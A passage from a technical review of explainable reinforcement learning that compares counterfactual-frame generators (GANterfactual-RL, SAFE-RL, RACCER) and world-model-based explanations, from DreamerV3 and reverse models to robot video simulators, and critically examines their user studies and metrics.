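Huber and colleagues excluded seven people from the newer method's group and none from the group without counterfactual frames, which may have helped the newer method. One reason for exclusion, never looking at the counterfactual frames, could only apply to people who had them, so the other group may have kept more of its careless participants. Even if all seven had stayed in and scored 0, the newer method's average would still have been 1.27, well above 0.80.

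The older method's result is surprising because, in most of its frames, the agents did not choose the action given in the caption. Huber and colleagues had expected these frames to mislead people, and tested only whether the group would do worse. The p-value of 0.953 implies roughly 0.05 for a test in the opposite direction, so the frames may have helped. As in the Space Invaders study, people may have noticed which objects kept changing, which would be enough to name the important one. People who saw GANterfactual-RL's frames may also have done this. If the validity rates in the table also held for the study's frames, about seven of the 15 that each person saw were wrong about the agent's action.

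The second task was meant to measure whether people trusted the right agent. For each pair of agents, participants chose one to play for them if the goal was to score more points, then chose again if the goal was to survive longer. No group did significantly better than another, and if anything the GANterfactual-RL group did slightly worse. The survival agent lasted about nine times as long as the blue-ghost agent but scored less than half as many points, and Huber and colleagues point out that people often assume a player who survives longer will score more. A participant could therefore understand that the survival agent avoids ghosts and still wrongly choose it to score points.

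Counterfactual frames did not make people more satisfied with the explanations either. On a scale from 1 to 5, average satisfaction in the understanding task was 3.77 without the frames and 3.20 with the older method. For the newer method, a test for higher satisfaction than without the frames gave a p-value of 0.996, which strongly suggests that satisfaction was lower. Some participants in both groups complained about visual flaws.

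All three groups saw the same selected frames, so the study measured what generated frames add to real ones. It did not compare these still frames with the video clips that HIGHLIGHTS normally shows.

### Using a heat map to limit the changes

Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE-RL*, tried to keep the generator away from irrelevant parts of the image. Their GAN receives a heat map m of the pixels that matter most to the agent, with values between 0 and 1, and one of its losses penalises changes elsewhere:

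L_fuse = average of ‖(s − s') ⊙ (1 − m)‖₁

The symbol ⊙ denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The penalty for a change is a tenth of its size where m is 0.9 and nine tenths where m is 0.1.

Another SAFE-RL loss, the average of −log π(a'|s'), uses the agent's own policy where Huber and colleagues used D_cls. SAFE-RL also generates all four recent frames that the agent takes as input. GANterfactual-RL generates one frame and copies it, so it cannot show, for example, which way a ball is moving. The drawback of SAFE-RL is that it needs the agent's weights.

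Samadi and colleagues tested three agents in each of five environments, including simulated driving on a motorway and at a roundabout. The table gives the range of validity across the three agents.

| Environment | Olson | Huber | Samadi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 81–100% | 74–78% | 99–100% |
| Roundabout | Training failed | 28–82% | 60–100% |
| Pong | 71–96% | 66–85% | 94–100% |
| Space Invaders | 71–100% | 30–35% | 46–57% |
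| Ms Pacman | 76–100% | 25–41% | 39–43% |

In one motorway example, an agent had chosen to speed up. To make it slow down, SAFE-RL surrounded its car with others, and to make it move left, it blocked the lanes ahead and to the right. Samadi and colleagues took this as a sign that the agent's policy was sensible. The added cars are easy to interpret, but SAFE-RL altered between 49 and 58 per cent of the pixels in the motorway images, so some of the effect could come from changes that a viewer would not notice.

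Olson and colleagues' method has high validity scores in the last two rows, but Samadi and colleagues found that it was producing repeated scenes. Validity has a weakness as a measure: a generator could score 100 per cent by ignoring the original frame and returning one stock picture for each action, which would explain nothing about that frame. Olson and colleagues' method had scored only 17 to 28 per cent in Huber and colleagues' tests, which used different agents and settings, so validity figures from separate papers are hard to compare.

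Samadi and colleagues did not test SAFE-RL's frames on people. They argue that the method should help users because the two earlier methods did and because it makes smaller changes. But if people learn mainly from which objects keep changing, smaller changes may not help them.

### Few methods, and a test outside games

Saulières's survey covers five counterfactual-state methods, and only these three use GANs. Of the other two, one makes changes its designers chose beforehand, such as moving the player, and the other searches for states the agent could reach. User studies are also uncommon in the wider field, where Saulières counts 55 among 238 works on explaining reinforcement learning.

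In 2025, *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* still described research on counterfactual explanations for reinforcement learning as limited compared with work on classifiers. For image classifiers, *FiRe* (2026) describes diffusion models as a major direction because they produce realistic images, although an early diffusion method was slow.

The method that searches for reachable states is Gajcin and Dusparic's *RACCER* (2023). Gajcin (2025), in *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, argues that similarity between states is a poor measure of closeness when an agent acts over time. Moving Ms Pacman across the maze changes few pixels but takes many moves. RACCER therefore tries out sequences of actions A in the environment and looks for a state where the agent would choose a', while minimising

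L = α·(number of actions) + β·(1 − F) + γ·(1 − C)

F is high when the agent's own policy is likely to take those actions, and C is high when the actions reliably lead to the result despite chance. The weights α, β and γ set the importance of each part.

In a user study on a grid game, people rated RACCER's examples as more useful, detailed and complete than GANterfactual-RL's. Gajcin reports that RACCER's examples also helped them understand the agent better. But they were no better at telling agents apart, with 53 per cent correct against 59 per cent for GANterfactual-RL (p = 0.65). Huber and colleagues' study also found that understanding one agent better did not help people compare several.

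In August 2026, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic applied GANterfactual-RL and RACCER outside games, to programs that adjust their own behaviour as conditions change, in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*. The paper introduces a software library, EARL, which includes a version of GANterfactual-RL that works on lists of numbers instead of images, and three versions of RACCER. RACCER-HTS searches a tree of future actions. RACCER-Advance also looks ahead, but with an evolutionary algorithm that keeps and recombines the most promising sequences. RACCER-Rewind goes back a few steps and looks for a different past.

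The test used a five-station simulation of New York's bike-sharing scheme. Each state has 38 features, such as the number of bikes at each station and the weather, and the agent decides how many bikes to move from one station to another. The researchers asked for explanations of 100 states.

| Method | Time per explanation | Features changed | Plausible states |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | Under 0.001 s | 69% | 82% |
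| RACCER-HTS | 191 s | 31% | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance | 35 s | 57% | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind | 71 s | 59% | 100% |

GANterfactual-RL took about 16 hours to train but was then almost instant. It changed about 26 of the 38 features on average, compared with about 12 for RACCER-HTS, and with so many changes a user has little idea which ones mattered. RACCER finds its states by running a simulator, so they are all plausible, but it cannot work without one. The 82 per cent figure for GANterfactual-RL may overstate how many of its states are plausible, because a state only had to satisfy three rules about station capacity and could still contain more bikes than the whole scheme owns.

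Every method found an explanation for 99 per cent of the states, but the target was easy because any change of action counted. The agent had 250 combinations of stations and numbers of bikes to choose from, so moving eight bikes instead of seven was enough. A manager is more likely to ask why the bikes went to one station and not another.

The researchers did not test the explanations on users. They suggest filtering GANterfactual-RL's output for implausible states, which is practical because the method is fast. It could generate a state for each of the other 249 actions in about 0.2 seconds, and a program could then discard any state that broke a rule or did not lead the agent to choose the intended action.

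## 2023 to 2026: using an agent's world model to show what it expected

RACCER needs a simulator, and GANterfactual-RL needs a generator trained after the agent. A model-based agent already has a world model that can do part of both jobs. It learns this model during training and uses the model's predictions to improve its policy. If the world model has a decoder, the decoder can turn those predictions into images that show a user what the agent expected to happen, or what it would have expected after a different action.

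### A world model inside the agent

DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe, learned over 150 tasks with the same settings. Four parts of its world model matter for explanation:

- The sequence model keeps a running memory h, which it updates from the previous memory, code and action.
- The encoder turns the current image into a code z, with the help of h.
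- The dynamics predictor guesses z from h alone, without seeing the image.
- The decoder rebuilds the image from h and z.

Further networks predict the reward and whether the run continues. All of them learn from recorded runs. The decoder learns by reducing its reconstruction error, and the dynamics predictor by reducing

L_dyn = max(1, KL(encoder's distribution over z ‖ predictor's distribution over z))

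The maximum switches this loss off once the divergence falls below 1 nat, so that training can focus on images and rewards. Suppose the encoder gives the right one of two codes a probability of 1, while the predictor gives each a probability of 0.5. The divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats, so this loss does nothing to improve the predictor. If the two codes differ only in where a shot is falling, an imagined picture could show the shot in the wrong place half the time.

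Since the recordings include the actions, the world model can estimate P(s'|s,a) separately from the policy.

The policy then trains inside the world model. Starting from a recorded state, the policy picks an action and the dynamics predictor supplies the next code. The two repeat this for up to 16 steps without decoding any pictures. A critic network estimates the total reward, which the policy learns to increase. Hafner and colleagues decoded some longer predictions to show what the world model had learned. For a maze and a walking robot, the model predicted the next 45 frames of an unseen video from five images and the list of actions.

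### Imagined runs as explanations

An imagined run follows the trajectory formula from the background section, with the learned dynamics P̂ in place of P:

π(a₀|s₀) · P̂(s₁|s₀,a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · P̂(s₂|s₁,a₁) · …

The agent's own policy chooses every action, so any mistakes about the future come from the world model P̂. Those mistakes can be informative, because the policy trained on P̂. If P̂ predicts that the Space Invaders ship survives a direct hit, that may be why the ship doesn't dodge. A separately trained generator could make the same mistake without having influenced the agent.

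An engineer can also replace the first action with one the user suggests and let the policy continue from there. *CODEX* (Mathes, Inman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that has to fetch an apple quickly but takes the lift, although the stairs are shorter. In the imagined run that starts with the stairs, the robot falls and can't get up. The user learns that either the lift was a sensible choice or the world model is wrong about stairs.

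If the robot works like DreamerV3, it draws each action from its policy without looking ahead, so the imagined fall is not a step in its decision. The policy may have learned to avoid stairs from falls predicted during training, but the world model was changing throughout, and the engineer can usually query only the final version. That version might predict a fall even if the policy selects the lift for some other reason.

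The pictures can mislead too, because the policy receives h and z, not the decoded image. In DreamerV3, training the decoder also shapes the codes, but *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) describes a world model that learns without reconstructing images and a decoder trained separately, only for visualisation. If an object is missing from such a picture, the decoder may be at fault, as with the reconstructed states discussed earlier.

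CODEX condenses real and imagined runs into text. Mathes and colleagues used DreamerV2, the previous version of the algorithm, on grid mazes and two small StarCraft II games. For the mazes, a program identifies where the objects are and which way the player faces, then writes short tags such as "The door is open." A language model converts the tags to lists of numbers, a clustering algorithm groups similar tags, and the summary keeps one or more from each group. This cut the 145 tags of one maze run to 11. The decoder sometimes produced invalid images, so Mathes and colleagues added tags for a player facing no valid direction and a door that was not clearly open or closed. They measured how well the tags clustered and read the summaries, but did not test the summaries on users or report how accurate the imagined runs were.

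### Running the model backwards

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues argue that showing users an imagined future often doesn't tell them what they want to know. A user who wanted the agent to do something else usually knows what would have happened if it had. They want to know why the agent didn't do it and what they could change so that it would. The paper's hypothetical example is a robot that ignores a pallet because of the pallet's colour. The user cannot retrain the robot but could change the pallet if they knew that the colour mattered.

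Singh and colleagues therefore add a reverse world model to DreamerV3. It predicts the state before an action from the action and the state after it, P(s_t|s_{t+1},a_t). It trains alongside the ordinary model on a copy of the same recordings, which their program prepares in three steps:

1. Remove the rewards and the markers for the end of a run.
2. Reverse the order of the remaining data.
3. Shift the actions so that each image is paired with the action that led to it.

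To produce an explanation, the system takes the action a° that the user wanted and the state that would have followed it. The reverse model uses these to generate a state that could have come before, and the decoder turns that state into a picture. Singh and colleagues describe the generated state as the one the agent should have been in to choose a°.

The test world was a modified version of Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, in which the agent makes coffee from a fictional recipe. The ingredients include lava and milk straight from a cow, so participants couldn't rely on what they knew about coffee. Suppose someone has removed the cow, and the agent wanders about when the user wanted it to collect milk. Given the action of collecting milk and the resulting milk in the inventory, the reverse model might generate a picture of the agent standing next to a cow. The real screen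 shows only grass there, so the user can see that the cow is missing.

### The coffee study

Singh and colleagues trained four agents, each in a world that never changed. They deliberately overfitted the agents, so that each learned its world too closely to cope with even a small change. They then altered each world and recorded the agent failing to make coffee or making it inefficiently.

Seventy people aged 19 to 73 took part through the online platform Prolific and were randomly assigned to two groups. Everyone watched a video of each failure and saw four snapshots from it, one from the moment the agent left the best route and three from random moments. For 37 people, each snapshot came with a picture from the reverse model. The other 33 saw only the video and snapshots. Participants then chose one of four objects and one of four verb phrases to say what had been tampered with. Only one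 of the 16 combinations was right, so guessing would succeed about 6 per cent of the time.

| What had changed | Correct with generated pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Non-essential object removed | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Essential object moved | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Essential object obstructed | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Essential object removed | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All four scenarios | 64.9% | 26.5% |

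The difference was statistically significant in every scenario, with p-values from 0.00001 to 0.006. These values match those of a one-sided Fisher's exact test, but two-sided tests would also give values below 0.01.

For the bottom row, the paper reports a p-value below 0.00001. The test behind it treats the 280 answers as independent, but each person gave four of them, and a careful person probably did well on several. The evidence is therefore weaker than the p-value suggests, but it is still strong even in the worst case, where each person's four answers carry no more information than one. With only 70 independent answers, a gap of 38 percentage points would be about 3.2 standard errors from zero, which corresponds to a two-sided p-value of roughly 0.001.

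People who saw the generated pictures were also more satisfied with the explanation (p ≈ 0.004), reported more trust (p ≈ 0.034) and found the task less demanding (p ≈ 0.0001). The average time per scenario was similar, at 3.55 minutes with the pictures and 3.68 without them.

These ratings are harder to interpret than the answers. The satisfaction questions for both groups were about an "error report", but the report given to the group without generated pictures contained little that could count as an explanation. Extra images alone don't guarantee higher satisfaction, though, since satisfaction seems to have fallen in Huber and colleagues' study. Singh and colleagues interpret the trust scores as trust in the agent, but one question is about whether the person is wary of "the tool". Participants had just watched agents go wrong four times, so some may have been rating the report rather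 than the agent.

### Understanding the policy or comparing two pictures

The study shows convincingly that the pictures helped people find what had changed. Singh and colleagues conclude that the pictures significantly improved people's understanding of the agent's policy, but it is much less clear whether people needed to understand the policy to find the change.

The policy does affect the reverse model, through the recordings. By Bayes' rule, an ideal reverse model would give each earlier state s a probability proportional to

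d(s) · π(a|s) · P(s'|s,a)

where d(s) is how often s occurs in the recordings and π is the policy that produced them. States in which the agent tends to choose a therefore get more weight, but so do states that are merely common. Suppose the wanted action leads to the same outcome from two states. The first makes up 90 per cent of the relevant recordings, and the agent chooses the action there 20 per cent of the time. The second makes up 10 per cent, and the agent chooses it there 95 per cent of the time. Their weights are 0.18 and 0.095, so the reverse model would generate the first state about 65 per cent of the time, even though the agent usually does something else there.

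The recordings also come from the whole of training, so they include the behaviour of many earlier policies. An experimenter could check a generated picture by passing it through the agent's own encoder and reading the policy's probability for a°, though they would also need a plausible memory h. The paper's procedure doesn't include this check, which would have been worthwhile because many of Huber and colleagues' frames failed a similar one.

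The formula also suggests a simpler explanation for the study's result. The agents had never experienced a moved, blocked or missing object, so d(s) was zero for the altered states. A reverse model that has learned its data well will therefore generate scenes from the original world. Participants saw such a scene next to a snapshot of the altered world and were asked what had been altered. They could answer by comparing the two pictures, without knowing anything about the agent.

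The difference between the pictures is a fair explanation of why these agents fail, because they are overfitted and their world has changed since training. A more robust agent would cope with most changes, so a picture of its training world might differ from the current scene in ten ways, only one of which causes it to fail. Participants in this study never had to tell a harmful change from a harmless one.

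The scenario with a missing non-essential object came closest to requiring this. The recipe did not need the object, so people had to realise that the agent somehow depended on it anyway, which is the kind of quirk the pallet example describes. Only 10 of 37 people with generated pictures got it right, compared with 1 of 33 without them.

In response to worries about overfitting, Singh and colleagues say that the reverse model learns from the same data as the agent and its ordinary world model. They say this gives insight into the agent's expectations that would be hard to get from an outside explainer. The shared data is a good reason to believe that the pictures show a world familiar to the agent. But it doesn't make the pictures specific to the agent's policy, because a plain recording of the training world would show the same world.

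A third group of participants could settle how much the reverse model contributed. They would see each snapshot beside a real frame of the same place in the original world, chosen without the reverse model. If they also found about 65 per cent of the causes, the benefit would come from seeing the original world. If the people shown generated pictures did clearly better, the reverse model would also be helping.

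Neither result would show whether people could predict the agent's behavior. Testing that would require asking participants a new question, such as whether the agent would still collect milk if the cow were two squares to the left. The paper's larger aim is to let users control an agent by rearranging its surroundings, but that this would work also remains a hypothesis, because participants diagnosed failures without trying to fix them.

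### Video models of robots

Singh and colleagues used a small grid world with simple graphics. Since 2025, researchers have built world models for real robots from large video generators, many of them diffusion models. They use these models mainly to train and evaluate policies. Apparently no published study has tested whether the generated videos help people understand an agent, but some of the methods could serve as explanations.

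In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) fine-tuned the video generator Veo 2 on robot data to predict what the robot's four cameras will show after a given series of movements. An image editor first changes a photograph of the scene, for example by adding an unfamiliar object. The policy then chooses actions based on the generated video, and Veo 2 predicts what the cameras would show next. This resembles Frost and colleagues' method of filming an agent somewhere new, but uses a video model instead of the simulator.

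In one generated video, the robot had been told to put a pink brush in a bowl but reached for a banana instead. The team found that many failures with unfamiliar objects were of this kind. This is useful to know about the policy, and people can see it without technical knowledge. To check the system, the team ran more than 1,600 trials on real robots, some of them in physical copies of the edited scenes. The success rates predicted from the videos put the kinds of change in almost the correct order of difficulty. They had a correlation of 0.86 with the real success rates but were too low. People's only role in this evaluation was to score whether the robot had succeeded.

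A model can predict success rates well and still show the wrong failures. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same robot policies in seven world models and in an ordinary simulator, and compared the failures. It distinguished planning failures, such as going for the wrong object, from execution failures, such as dropping the right one. On average, the rates of each type in the world models differed from those in the simulator by 16 to 34 percentage points. Repeated runs in the simulator differed by only 6 points.

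In one task, a policy had to arrange blocks by size. In the simulator, it failed while grasping the smallest block in 66 per cent of runs and while placing it in 16 per cent. In one of the world models, it failed while grasping the block in 6 per cent of runs and while placing it in 46 per cent. An engineer who watched the generated videos would try to improve how the policy places the block, although grasping caused more failures in the simulator.

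The models also underestimated the effects of small changes to a scene. Zhang and colleagues picked 60 pairs of similar scenes between which a policy's success rate changed sharply, and the models understated the change in 400 of 420 comparisons. For example, turning a bottle by a further 20 degrees cut one policy's success rate from 100 per cent to zero. Four models predicted a rise, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points. This is a serious problem for counterfactual examples, which depend on the effects of small changes.

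Some newer policies generate the video themselves. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) describes a single diffusion model that produces the robot's next actions and a video of the predicted outcome. This video is more closely tied to the policy than one from a separate generator, because the same network produces the video and the actions when the robot acts.

In *GreenWAM*, Sidorov, Kornilov and colleagues (2026) used videos of this kind to investigate failures. Each time their simulated robot planned its next movements, they decoded the predicted frames and compared them with what happened. They reviewed 20 failures in familiar scenes and 20 in scenes with new backgrounds, lighting, clutter and table heights. In 19 of the 20 familiar scenes, the video correctly predicted what happened, including the failure. In one of these 19, the video showed the blocks ending up in the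 wrong order, and the robot then stacked them that way. In the changed scenes, 13 of the 20 failures came from how the model interpreted the scene. Either the predicted video differed from what happened, or it showed the robot grasping the wrong object, which the robot then did.

The videos therefore help distinguish a robot that misjudges what its actions will do from one that predicts the result correctly but still acts wrongly. These faults need different fixes. But the videos don't explain why the model chose the wrong order for the blocks. The model produces actions and video together, but the actions may not depend on the video, since both could follow from something earlier in the network. Sidorov and colleagues reviewed the failures themselves, so it is unclear whether an outsider would sort them the same way.

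Chance also matters when answering "what if" questions. In the earlier example of the slippery fork, suppose the agent chose left, slipped and ended up on the right-hand road. If someone asks what would have happened had it chosen right, an ordinary world model simulates a new attempt and predicts the right-hand road 90 per cent of the time. But with the same slip, the agent would have ended up on the left. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) develops world models that can predict this by altering a recorded run while keeping its chance events the same. It uses them to train policies, but the same approach would also help explain a particular accident.

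Even then, the model has to predict failure when an alternative action would fail. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) reports that the values a released robot world model assigned to successful and failed runs differed by only 0.002 on average. Further training on 140 failures, which the researchers made by changing the actions partway through recorded runs, widened the gap to 0.124. Training on 140 of the policy's own failures widened it to 0.014. A user who asks the original model why a robot didn't try another grasp could see a video in which that grasp works, even if the real robot would have dropped the object.
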